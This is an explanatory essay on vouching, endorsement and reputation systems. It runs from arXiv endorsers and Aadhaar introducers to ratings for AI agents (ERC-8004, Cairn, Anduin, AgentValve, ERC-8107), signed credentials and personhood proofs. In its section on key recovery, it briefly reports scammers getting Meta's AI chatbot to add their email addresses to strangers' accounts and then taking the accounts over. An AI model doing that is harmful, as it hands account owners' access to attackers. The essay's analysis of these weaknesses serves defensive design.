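arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before journals review them, began by opening a closed network. In the 1980s the big institutes mailed printed papers only to their friends. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, recalls in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that he sat in a hallway as a student, waiting for a professor to throw them out. The site started in 1991 and ran on reputation, since its users were professionals who would be embarrassed by a bad paper. Established authors' papers still usually pass with little scrutiny, and new authors get a closer look.

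For years a university email address was usually enough for a first submission to arXiv. That was a weak test, because universities give addresses to many people who don't do research, and Data & Society observes that institutional domains were never meant to confer authority. arXiv announced that it would stop accepting such an address on its own from 21 January 2026. Science journalist Jones (2026) reports that newcomers now need an established author in their field to endorse them. Ralph Wijers, the chair of arXiv's editorial council, blamed a rise in fraudulent submissions, many of them written by AI. He said the rule was meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

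According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's instructions, a newcomer in mathematics doesn't need to request an endorsement if they have an institutional email address and a claim to a paper that a co-author has already posted. Everyone else has to find an endorser. arXiv suggests asking a thesis adviser or a professor in the same department, or otherwise emailing people who have written related papers, though not in large numbers.

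One endorsement is enough for a new author to submit to arXiv. Endorsers must know the author or have seen the paper, and the paper must suit the field, but they don't have to check that it is correct. arXiv can withdraw a careless endorser's right to endorse, but it keeps endorsement decisions private, so the endorser doesn't risk their standing among colleagues.

A doctoral student can ask someone in their department for an arXiv endorsement, while somebody working alone has to persuade a stranger. The *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, argues that this puts people outside institutions at a structural disadvantage. The researcher, who had disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, quotes arXiv's reply that "we cannot make exceptions". This is one person's account of one exchange, and arXiv points out that people without an endorsement can still publish on their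 own websites or in journals.

Endorsers also need a way to judge strangers. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist who gets many endorsement requests, and more since generative AI, has published his rules in *ArXiv Endorsement Protocol*. The first of his three tests is whether the applicant has a verified LinkedIn profile. LinkedIn mostly verifies people by having an outside company check a government document. So although arXiv stopped relying on a weak credential and turned to human endorsers, this endorser asks applicants for a stronger credential.

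The new rule did not stop the growth. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Boboris (2026) notes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that submissions per author were also rising sharply, which a check on newcomers can't prevent. In October arXiv limited everyone, however well known, to two papers a month. It had already warned authors that they could be suspended for a year for submitting unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, as CERN Courier (2026) reported in July.

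### People without papers

Vouching gives people without documents a way in. In its *ID4D Global Dataset 2021*, the World Bank estimated that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, roughly half of them children whose births nobody had registered. Most lived in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. The estimate comes from household surveys and birth records because people without papers don't appear in the registers that would otherwise be used to count them.

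India planned for people without documents when it began to issue Aadhaar numbers in 2010. Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number linked to a person's photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. An applicant without documents could enroll through an "introducer", such as a teacher or village official, whom a local authority or another enrolling body had approved. Introducers needed Aadhaar numbers of their own. They confirmed the applicant's name and address and were answerable for false statements, and the system recorded who had vouched for whom.

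Software then compared the applicant's fingerprints and irises with those of everyone already enrolled to determine whether the applicant was already on file. The introducer only had to know who the applicant was. The Ğ1 currency relies on its members both to identify applicants and to detect duplicates, but they can do only the identifying well.

Very few people enrolled in Aadhaar through an introducer. The Wire reported that in 2015 the authority that runs Aadhaar disclosed, in reply to a freedom-of-information request, that 219,096 of about 835 million people had enrolled this way, or roughly one in 3,800. Demand may have been small, because many poor Indians already had a ration card or voter card, and relatives could enrol through the head of their household. But people who needed an introducer may also never have heard of one, and the figures don't include people who gave up.

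Britain also accepts vouching. *How to accept a vouch as evidence of someone's identity*, a government guide, describes a vouch as a declaration from someone who knows the person, and requires the organisation to check the voucher too. The passport office has long used a similar method. First-time adult applicants need a countersignature from someone who has known them for at least two years, isn't a relative or partner, and either works in a recognised profession or is of good standing in the community. The countersigner must normally hold a passport.

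In both countries, the person who vouches must have papers. The state can therefore extend its records to people known by somebody already on record, and can trace a false vouch to a person it can punish. This helps a farm worker whose schoolteacher remembers him. It does much less for refugees or people who have fled violent families, who may have neither documents nor acquaintances who are allowed to vouch for them.

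The state also has to decide how many people each person can vouch for. In Canadian federal elections, a voter without identification can vote if another voter from the same polling station vouches for them. Each voter can normally vouch for only one person, so an attacker would need a separate accomplice on the electoral roll for every false vote. This prevents vouching from multiplying fake voters as it could in Douceur's examples. But it also means that a shelter worker who knows forty residents can vouch for only one of them. Canada therefore lets shelters issue letters confirming where residents live, which voters can use as one of the two documents they need.

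## Ratings for AI agents and how they have held up

Canada can limit each voter to one vouch because it knows who its voters are and they are the same people at the next election. Neither is true of AI agents. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the payment system AgentValve, put the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October 2026. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so nobody can quietly change an old entry. Some of these agents choose and pay for services without a person approving each purchase, so they need a way to judge strangers. Several projects have tried to give agents the kind of record that sellers have on eBay.

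### What an agent's record belongs to

An agent consists of an AI model, its instructions, its stored memories, its tools and an account or key by which others recognise it. Its operator can replace everything except the account or key in an afternoon. Suppose a translation agent has a thousand good ratings and its operator switches it to a cheaper model. The next customer will find that the agent's signature is still valid, which shows that the same party holds the key, but the ratings describe the old model's work.

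*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that an agent survives a change of model, because the agent consists of its identity, memory and code, and the model is a replaceable part. This definition suits an owner who wants an assistant to carry on with unfinished work, but customers care about the agent's conduct, which may well change with the model.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a way to measure how an agent changes when its model is switched. A tester runs the agent before and after the switch, and a separate model scores the outputs without seeing the agent's internal state. The tester counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same agent. An operator could do this before an update, but customers usually can't do it afterwards because they no longer have access to the old version.

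*New Model, Old Habits* (2026) looks at agents that keep their history when their model changes. It suggests that the new model may adopt the reasoning patterns and tool use in that history, so an agent's memory could preserve some of its conduct, good or bad, after the change.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, note that older reputation methods such as EigenTrust assume fairly stable identities. These methods don't account for an agent whose code is replaced, or one that earns its record on one subject and then misbehaves on another. The paper proposes linking the responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain identity. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) would also include the model version, the tasks the agent may perform and evidence of its past behaviour.

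If a record is tied to an exact version of an agent, every update starts a new one. An operator who updates monthly never has more than a month of ratings, and one who fixes a security flaw loses the ratings earned before the fix. If the record stays with the agent's name instead, customers rely on ratings of versions no longer in use.

Operators can also copy agents at will. If a thousand copies work under one key, they share one record, so a dishonest operator can cheat a thousand customers before the first complaint appears. The possible gain is a thousand times larger, but the operator still risks only one reputation. If each copy has its own key, the operator has a thousand fake identities, each able to do competent work.

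### Finding somebody who answers for the agent

When others shun an AI agent, the person or organisation it acts for, called its principal, loses income. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, recommends giving each human at most one root credential and tying every agent to a human principal in a way that other agents can see. If a hundred agents praise the same service and all trace back to one principal, a reputation system can disregard the praise.

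Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or roughly 90 agents per person.

The technical standards for such credentials exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues them to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. A commercial platform can certify its own agents but has no incentive to certify anybody else's, and people who run agents on their own computers have no obvious issuer. Withdrawing a credential is also hard if no central body stays in touch with everyone who might check it. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

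Someone also has to issue the root credential. Reid and colleagues note that existing ways to limit people to one account often rely on state documents, or on a phone number or credit card issued after an identity check. Under this plan, an agent's reputation would rest on verifying its principal's identity. The man who opened 46 accounts at ABN AMRO with stolen documents could have registered 46 principals the same way, unless the issuer compared faces.

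A name registry is a more modest step. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation took over the Agent Name Service, an open standard that builds on internet domain names and the certificates websites already use. Its seven specification documents cover how to name and register agents, record versions, publish identities and watch them for unauthorised changes, and how agents can verify one another. Eleven organisations support the standard.

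For example, an airline's booking agent could have a name under the airline's domain, and a customer's agent could verify it before paying. This works well when the customer already knows the airline. Anyone can buy an unused domain for a few dollars, so an unfamiliar name proves only that its holder controls the domain. The service does not record whether the agent does good work.

### ERC-8004, a public registry of ratings

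ERC-8004 (Ethereum Request for Comments 8004) is a standard for listing and rating AI agents on a blockchain. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, where transactions cost less.

An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. A reputation registry stores feedback as a number with optional labels for what it measures, such as uptime. Any account can rate an agent except the agent's owner and authorised operators. Raters can choose to attach proof that they paid for the service. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had put it into service on these blockchains by mid-May.

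Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected everything written to the two working registries by 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
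| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback once it is removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one piece of feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no link to a file. Ratings were also sparse from the start. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), which covers an earlier period, found only 980 pieces of feedback from 197 accounts on Ethereum.

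The numbers are also hard to interpret because raters can use any scale. Some entries labeled "review" use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100. On the Base blockchain, 730 entries record revenue, and values go as high as about 5,000. An average of all of an agent's feedback may therefore mix dollar amounts with star ratings.

The registry's own summary function computes a plain average, which one reviewer can move as far as they like. To move an agent with *n* ratings and an average of *m* to a target *t*, a reviewer submits

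*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *n*·*m*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero, and the contract accepts numbers far larger than that. Limiting ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 would prevent this, but high ratings could still inflate an average. For example, one rating of 100 raises an agent with five ratings averaging 88 to an average of 90. Counting only feedback on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed just one rating of 100 to reach 90.

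Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback included neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Some reviewers might have paid without saying so, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of transfer that agents normally pay with, and found that only 6.2% had.

### How the researchers identified the fakes

A new blockchain account needs someone to send it a little currency to pay its first transaction fee. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer to the account that first funded it, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose funding led back to the same account, and they merged groups across the three blockchains. An owner can get around the rule against rating one's own agent by sending a few cents to a new account and rating the agent from there.

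Shared funding alone doesn't prove fraud, because one person may have paid the first fees for a group of genuine colleagues. A careful attacker can also avoid detection by funding each account from a different source. Xiong and colleagues therefore also looked at behaviour. They found groups that moved through long lists of agents while reusing the same scores and labels, and one account on Base that had rated a single agent 1,181 times. BNB Smart Chain had only 76 reviewers, so the flagged 59.2% are about 45 accounts, and they wrote nearly all of the feedback. The percentages may be somewhat off, but these accounts seem unlikely to be ordinary customers.

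Where an agent also had other feedback, the flagged reviewers' entries typically raised its average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues think programs were seeding the registry with automatic ratings, but they did not try to establish whether anybody lost money as a result. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments they could attribute to it, so there was little to steal, although that is still 259 times the price of a rating.

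The ERC-8004 specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks. Its designers expected others to build services that would assess the reviewers. As of May, such services had not solved the problem because they drew on the same feedback.

Each identity is also a token that its owner can transfer to another account. The contract clears the agent's payment address on transfer, but the feedback stays attached to the agent's number, so a buyer also acquires the agent's record. Banning transfers would block legitimate uses too. The platform Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate accounts.

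Xiong and colleagues suggest fixed scales for each label, medians instead of averages, a limit on each funder's influence and mandatory proof of a real payment or task. Attackers can meet the last requirement, which seems the strongest, by paying themselves. If the same person owns the buyer and the seller, the payment costs only the fee.

### Careful scoring still needs honest raters

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built Cairn, a rating service that avoids several of these weaknesses (*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026). Agents rate tools, data sources and each other from 0 to 1 against a written scale. Every score starts at 0.5, and Cairn limits how far one rating can move it, so a single rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only to 0.458. Ratings lose half their weight every three days. This partly solves the problem of replaced models, since last month's ratings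 hardly count.

In simulations of the scoring, when a minority of agents gave every other agent the worst possible rating, hardly any honest agents ended up with a bad reputation. When these dishonest raters approached half of the population, nearly all honest agents did. An attacker who can create accounts for a fraction of a cent can become the majority at any time, so this kind of scoring works only if something else limits fake identities.

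The simulation also included agents that behaved well at first and then began to cheat. Cairn caught 95% of them within the simulated period, and the rest when Chard and colleagues ran the simulation for longer. It caught them after they had begun to cheat, and because their ratings then faded, others tried them again and had to catch them again.

Avoiding badly rated agents made it harder to identify them. Cairn identified persistent liars almost perfectly when agents chose partners at random. But when agents refused to deal with anyone rated below a cut-off, nobody had new experiences with the liars to report, the old ratings expired, and detection collapsed.

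Chard and colleagues also tried Cairn's written scale on Moltbook. An AI model judged three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters, and the scores had no relation to "karma", the platform's own measure of standing. The median karma was 117 for the lowest-scoring group and 116 for the highest. This suggests that popularity among agents is a poor guide to the quality of what they write, though the test covered comments rather than transactions and relied on an AI judge. A second model largely agreed with the first.

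### Anduin: counting only money that the attacker can't get back

Paying a stranger costs an attacker money, but paying himself does not. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) base the rating system in *Anduin* on this difference. They did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar that agents mostly use for such payments.

Ramji and colleagues use data from x402, a convention for paying within ordinary web requests. A server answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment order. The data cover about 66 million such payments from 23 March to 26 August 2026, between 162,882 buyers and 50,390 providers. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

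Suppose Carol's agent wants a weather service and has never used one. Anduin starts with the providers her agent has already paid, such as a map service. It finds other buyers who have paid the map service and looks at which weather services they pay. Every route runs from Carol's agent to a provider it knows, then to another buyer, then to the new provider. Each link is weighted, in the simplest version by the dollars paid over it in the past 90 days.

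In the example Ramji and colleagues give, the buyer has paid the known provider $4. Two other buyers connect it to the new one. Call them Dan and Eve. Dan has paid $8 to each service and Eve has paid $1 to each. Anduin offers three ways to score the weather service:

- The flow score is the largest amount that could pass from Carol's agent to the weather service if no link carried more than its weight. Only $4 can leave Carol's agent, so the score is 4.
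- The sum score gives Dan and Eve a separate copy of Carol's $4. Dan's route can carry 4 and Eve's can carry 1, so the score is 5.
- The amplified score multiplies Carol's $4 by the number of buyers who connect the two services, here two, and lets them share the resulting $8. Dan's route can carry all of it, so the score is 8.

The flow score is the most cautious, but it gave tied scores to candidates for 78% of the buyers in the test. The other two scores are higher when a provider has several independent customers.

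### Why the score can't exceed the attacker's spending

Suppose an attacker owns a worthless weather service and wants Carol's agent to choose it. He can create any number of fake buyers and have them pay his service any amount, because the money returns to him. But Anduin counts a fake buyer only if it has also paid a provider that Carol's agent knows, such as the map service, so the attacker has to spend money that he doesn't get back.

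No honest buyer has paid the worthless service, so every route to it passes through a fake buyer and therefore includes a fake buyer's payment to an honest provider. If those payments total *m* dollars, they form a cut of capacity *m* between Carol's agent and the attacker, and by the maximum-flow theorem the flow score is at most *m*. The amplified score has the same limit, because Anduin multiplies only the links that leave Carol's agent, not the fake buyers' payments. In the sum score, each fake buyer contributes at most what it has paid to providers Carol's agent knows, so the total is also at most *m*.

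The limit doesn't depend on the number of fake buyers. Ten thousand fake buyers that together spend $5 at the map service can raise the score to 5 at most. A single fake buyer that spends $5 there can also raise it to 5 if Carol's agent has paid the service enough.

Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on 813 buyers. Using payments up to 21 June, they ranked an average of 381 candidate providers for each buyer, then checked which new provider the buyer paid in the next 30 days. The amplified score ranked that provider first for 22.8% of the buyers. Collaborative filtering, a common method, counts how many buyers who share a provider with the buyer in question have also paid the candidate. It ranked the right provider first for 23.2% of the buyers, and ranking providers by their total number of buyers did so for 3.7%.

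Anduin was therefore no more accurate than the common method, but it was much more expensive to manipulate. The table shows the minimum an attacker would have to spend in each case.

| Attacker's aim | Collaborative filtering | Anduin, amplified score |
|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| Top 10 for all 813 buyers | $100 | $1,145 |
| Top 25 for all 813 buyers | $50 | $554 |
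| First place for the 79 biggest buyers | $53 | $5,490 |
| First place for the biggest buyer | $1.86 | $291 |

The $8,259 equals 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days. It is 23 times the cost under collaborative filtering, but an attacker who only wants to rank in the top 25 pays far less.

### Where Anduin's guarantee gives way

The biggest buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, so an attacker could reach the top of its list for 2.3% of that sum, or $291, and would profit from any fraud against that buyer that brought in more. The guarantee makes attacks on the whole market expensive but protects a single large buyer much less.

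The proof also assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers that Carol's agent has paid. The median payment is one cent, so he may not find it hard to become one. Suppose he runs a genuine unit converter that Carol's agent has paid $4 over time. He can then create a hundred fake buyers who each pay $4 to the converter and $4 to the worthless weather service. All the money comes back to him, less a few dollars in fees. Under the sum and amplified scores, every fake buyer adds 4, so the weather service scores 400. The flow score would stay at 4, because Carol's agent paid the converter only $4.

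Payments are also weak evidence of satisfaction. Ramji and colleagues argue that any honest buyer's payment reflects genuine service. But a customer who pays once, gets nothing and never returns leaves the same payment record as a satisfied customer who needed the service only once. In the test data, 51% of buyer–provider pairs had exactly one payment. Each victim of a fraud would therefore improve the fraudster's score. The accuracy test doesn't detect this either, because it measures whether buyers went on to pay a provider, not whether they were satisfied.

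The attacker gets real maps or real data for his money, so if he needed them anyway, part of the attack costs him nothing extra.

Newcomers do badly, as in most reputation systems. A new buyer has no known providers and so gets no ratings, and Ramji and colleagues suggest that it start from someone's list of approved providers. A new provider has no rating until a connected buyer tries it. Even for the 813 established buyers, the provider they chose next was missing from the list in about 9% of cases. The test group is also small and unusual, because only 3,656 of the market's 136,646 buyers bought anything in the 30 days after the cut-off.

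Here too, it is unclear whether a record should belong to an agent or to the account it pays from. If several agents pay from one account, Anduin treats them as one buyer and mixes their histories. Ramji and colleagues would give each agent its own key under the shared account.

Weighting each link by the number of different days on which the buyer had paid raised the share of correct first places to 25.5%. An attacker would then have to wait as well as pay, though he could build up payment days for all his fake buyers at the same time.

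### AgentValve: limiting the payment instead of ranking the seller

An attacker who reaches the top of a list still has to get paid. AgentValve determines whether an agent's payment can go ahead and limits the total amount that honest agents can have at risk with dishonest ones.

Members extend trust to one another in amounts of money. To pay a stranger $5, an agent needs one or more chains of members connecting them, with a total of $5 in unused trust. The software reserves that trust until the buyer reports on the service. If the buyer complains, the software permanently deletes the reserved trust from every link. If the buyer is satisfied or doesn't report in time, the trust becomes available again, and a satisfied buyer also gains a direct $5 link to the seller.

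Under AgentValve, as under any limit of this kind, fake identities that trust each other don't increase the amount honest members have at risk. Zhang and colleagues attached up to 10,000 fake identities to regions of a network they had built from Ethereum transactions. The amount at risk grew with the number of fakes under two simple policies, which based the permitted payment on total positive feedback or total reported sales, but it did not change under AgentValve.

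In AgentValve, a new provider joins by paying a non-refundable fee, say $10, to one of a few founding members. Other agents can then risk up to $10 on the provider through that member, which means a cheat who pays $10 to steal $10 gains nothing. The method depends on the founding members being honest, so somebody has to choose them.

A malicious buyer can pay an honest seller through a chain of honest members, then report bad service to destroy trust all along the chain. Zhang and colleagues limit this damage by capping the length of the chains. The buyer also needs a link to an honest member, which he gets only by paying one and reporting that he was satisfied, and each complaint uses up some of that link. With chains of at most six links, he can destroy at most $5 of honest members' trust for every dollar he has paid them.

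The more immediate problem is that the network has too few links. In the Ethereum data, 44% of sampled payments could not have gone through under any rule for finding chains, because there was not enough trust between the two parties. Even with the most generous settings Zhang and colleagues reported, the software approved only half. In an artificial network with more links, it approved nearly all. Processing a common payment also costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum's prices, which is too much for a one-cent purchase.

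Zhang and colleagues add that AgentValve limits how much is at risk at any moment, but not the total loss over time. If an agent doesn't notice bad work before the deadline, trust in the seller stays intact and the seller can cheat it again. Positive reports increase the sum that others will risk, so a patient seller can still earn trust and then exploit it.

### ERC-8107: a web of trust for agents

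Agents can also vouch for each other directly, much as kernel developers do. *ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) proposes a registry where they would do this using readable account names, such as alice.eth, from the Ethereum Name Service. The proposal was still under review in late 2026.

An agent can give another agent "marginal" or "full" trust, either in general or for a particular kind of task. Whoever runs a joint project names a gatekeeper and admits an agent if a chain of endorsements leads from the gatekeeper to that agent. The chain can have up to five links by default, and never more than ten. The gatekeeper can also deny an agent, which blocks every chain that runs through that agent, no matter who else endorses it.

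Bryan takes the trust levels from OpenPGP but not the rule for combining them. GnuPG accepts either one full signature or three marginal ones, whereas ERC-8107 checks a single chain and requires each link to reach a minimum level, which is marginal by default. If marginal endorsements are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a chain of five is right only 33% of the time. A cautious project can require full trust at every link or a shorter chain.

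The ERC-8107 registry sets no limit on how many agents one member can endorse. If an honest agent endorses an attacker's name, the attacker can use that name to endorse a thousand others, and the gatekeeper's software will accept them all as long as the chain of endorsements is short enough. Under AgentValve, the same mistake would expose a fixed sum of money. But ERC-8107 needs no payment history, so a new agent can enter with one endorsement from a trusted member.

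Under ERC-8107, an agent keeps its name when its key changes, which helps an honest operator who has lost a key. The name also survives a change of owner, so whoever buys alice.eth, or registers it after Alice forgets to renew, inherits every endorsement that still names it and can begin to endorse others. Bryan recommends that endorsements for high-stakes work expire within 90 days and that projects check whether a name has changed hands, but the registry does not enforce either measure.

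## Joining reputation to signed credentials

AgentValve works only if its founding members are honest, and Anduin works only if an attacker doesn't own the providers its users already pay. Neither system's own records are enough to verify its condition. The main alternative to replacing credentials with reputation is to keep the credentials but issue them as digital signatures instead of images. Reputation is then needed only for what a signature can't show, mostly how a party is likely to behave.

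### Passport chips and passkeys

A bank's app that reads a passport's chip can detect any change to the data the state signed. An exact copy of the data on another chip would still pass this check, so many passports also hold a secret key that never leaves the chip. The app sends a random number, and only the original chip can sign it with that key. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has estimated that more than a billion chip passports are in circulation.

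The bank still needs a selfie and a good liveness test to find out who is holding the passport. If it also accepts a picture of the passport page, forgers will send a picture.

A passkey is a signing key that a device creates for one website. The device signs a login only for the web address where it registered the key, so a passkey, unlike a one-time code, gives a fake bank page at another address nothing it can use.

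The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that promotes passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in use. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had enabled at least one. But passwords remain widely used alongside passkeys (FIDO Alliance, *The State of Passkeys 2026*, 2026), and a thief can bypass the passkey on any account that still accepts a password. Like any other signing key, a passkey shows only that the same party has returned.

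### The European wallet

EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds identity data signed by the state and tied to a secret key on the device. A website can ask for particular items, such as a date of birth, and the wallet sends those with proof that the device holds the key. People don't have to use the wallet. According to the Estonian information system authority's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, public services must accept wallets from the end of 2026. Some private companies, in sectors such as banking and telecoms, must accept them a year later.

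Most countries won't be ready. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three had delivered a wallet. In late October *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker run by a wallet vendor, also counted three in production, but it noted that Denmark's wallet, though listed as live, lacks the full functions. In December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission was still working out how to certify the wallets. Liang (2026) reports in *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* that Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027 with around 40 partners.

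The wallet may also make people easier to track, as digital rights groups warn in Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). If someone shows the same signed data to two websites, the sites can compare the signatures and see that the visitor is the same. The state can prevent this by issuing many single-use copies. But a website that colludes with the state could still identify the visitor, because the state knows who received each copy.

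### Where signed credentials still depend on weak checks

A state can sign a credential that contains false information. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara et al., 2014) showed that face-recognition software would match a blended photo of two people to both of them. If a passport office accepts such a photo, both people can use the same passport, and its signature will be valid. The office can prevent this by taking the photograph itself. Vouching, such as Britain's countersignatures, also helps during the application because a forger would have to find someone with identity papers who is willing to lie.

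The procedure for replacing a lost key is another weak point. *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, by DiResta of Georgetown University, describes scammers who asked Meta's AI chatbot to add their email addresses to other people's accounts. It did, and they reset the passwords and took the accounts over. Many people also synchronise their passkeys through one Apple or Google account, so the security of their other accounts depends on that account's recovery procedure.

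People who know the owner could do this job better than a helpdesk. The owner names five friends in advance, and any three of them can approve a new key. If an impostor has a 10% chance of fooling each friend, and the friends judge independently, the chance of fooling at least three is about 0.9%. If each friend is reachable 90% of the time, at least three will be reachable about 99% of the time, so the owner won't be locked out often.

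The friends have to check properly, though. If a cloned voice raises the impostor's chance of fooling each friend to 50%, the chance of fooling at least three of the five is also 50%. Friends should approve a new key only after meeting the owner or asking about something that was never written down. A delay of a few days, with a warning to the old device, gives the real owner time to object. People without five reliable friends need another way to regain access, perhaps by visiting an office.

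### Whether the 2026 mathematics broke signatures

Most signatures in use depend on the difficulty of either finding a secret number from a point on an elliptic curve or factoring a very large number. AI systems solved several famous problems in 2026, but the results that look most threatening don't provide a way to forge signatures.

In October OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which said that a logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. An attacker could write the search for a signing key as a 3-SAT puzzle. But a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would become a puzzle with millions of unknowns, and the refutation doesn't show that solving it would be faster than the best known attack, which takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. RSA signatures, which depend on factoring, use longer keys because faster-than-exponential methods of factoring have been known for decades.

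Another result that month made signatures look safer. Most passkeys use one of the standard US elliptic curves, and some people had suspected that the National Security Agency chose the numbers behind those curves to create a backdoor. An Anthropic model worked out that the numbers came from an ordinary random number generator.

Nobody has proved that forging a digital signature is hard, and someone could have an unpublished attack. A passport stays valid for up to ten years, so issuers should be ready to replace a signature scheme long before they expect to need to.

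### One certificate per person

Many services need to know that a visitor is a person who doesn't already have an account, but they don't need the visitor's name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer, such as a government or a university, give each person at most one certificate for this purpose.

Suppose Carol wants to join a forum. When she enrolled, the issuer checked that she was a person it had not served before and certified a secret number *s* on her phone, without learning the number. In one common design, the phone now computes a pseudonym

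*p* = *H*(*s*, forum)

where *H* is a function that scrambles its inputs and that nobody can reverse. The phone sends *p* with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The proof shows that *p* comes from a certified secret, but not which one.

Carol gets the same pseudonym every time she visits the forum, so she can't open a second account, and if the forum bans her she can't come back. At an online shop she gets a different pseudonym, and the shop and the forum can't tell that both belong to her. These are the free but irreplaceable names that Friedman and Resnick wanted. But ten years of good conduct on the forum don't help her at the shop unless she chooses to link the two names.

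The proposal leaves open who the issuers should be. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, gives a formula for how this affects the limit. If a site accepts several issuers, and issuer *i* allows each person *k*ᵢ identities in a given period, then one person can hold at most

*N* ≤ *k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃ + …

identities on that site. With ten issuers that allow one each, that makes ten identities. A site that accepts a single issuer gets a strict limit of one, but shuts out everybody whom that issuer can't or won't serve.

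States are the obvious issuers, since they already keep registers of people. EU law requires each wallet's identity data to be unique within its member state. According to a Commission discussion paper, holding such data would be enough to indicate a human user if something limited reuse. Today's wallets don't limit it, because a user can delete the pseudonym they have for a website and get another.

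Only registered organisations may query a wallet, and registering would be a burden for small websites. Porcelli suggests that one registered issuer check the wallet and then sign a fixed number of tokens "blind" (without seeing them). The user can spend the tokens at any website that trusts the issuer, and the issuer can't recognise a token it signed, even if it works with the website. Computing time is not an obstacle to such schemes, since Microsoft's *Vega* can prove facts from a government credential, including that its holder is a person, in under a tenth of a second on an ordinary device.

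### Proving that people vouch for you without naming them

A personhood credential gives no information about its holder's conduct. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) adds that information by combining the credential with relationship credentials, which people sign for one another. *Zero Knowledge Proofs for the Decentralized Trust Graph* (Garg and Montgomery) works through two examples.

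In the simpler one, a cryptographer wants to prove that colleagues respect her work, without revealing which colleagues. Say she is Carol:

1. An issuer gives Carol and each of her colleagues a personhood credential.
2. Dan signs a statement that Carol is a cryptographer, and so do three others. Carol keeps the signed statements on her phone instead of publishing them.
3. A website asks for evidence. Carol's phone produces a proof that she holds a valid personhood credential and that at least four other people with valid ones have endorsed her.
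4. The website checks the proof. It learns that the statement is true, but not who the four are.

Carol's four endorsements are meaningful because the endorsers hold personhood credentials. Without these credentials, she could have generated four keys in a second and endorsed herself. The credentials limit the fake identities that make vouching unreliable, and the endorsements supply the information about people that the credentials lack.

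The other example is the Linux kernel. Carol, a developer, wants to prove that two chains of endorsements, each at most five steps long, connect her to Linus Torvalds, and that everyone along them meets the same condition. She doesn't need to know the whole of either chain. When Dan and Eve endorse her, each also gives her a proof that they meet the condition. Carol's phone combines the two proofs into a new one, which she can pass on to people she endorses while the chains stay secret.

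Garg and Montgomery first set aside the requirement that the two chains be separate. Anyone could check public chains for a shared link, but when the chains are secret, the proof itself has to show that there is none.

The framework's security depends partly on the mathematics preventing anyone from forging signatures, and preventing a cheat with realistic computing power from producing a valid proof of a false statement. Some proof systems also start from a shared string of numbers generated from a secret, and anyone who kept that secret could forge proofs. Vega avoids this setup.

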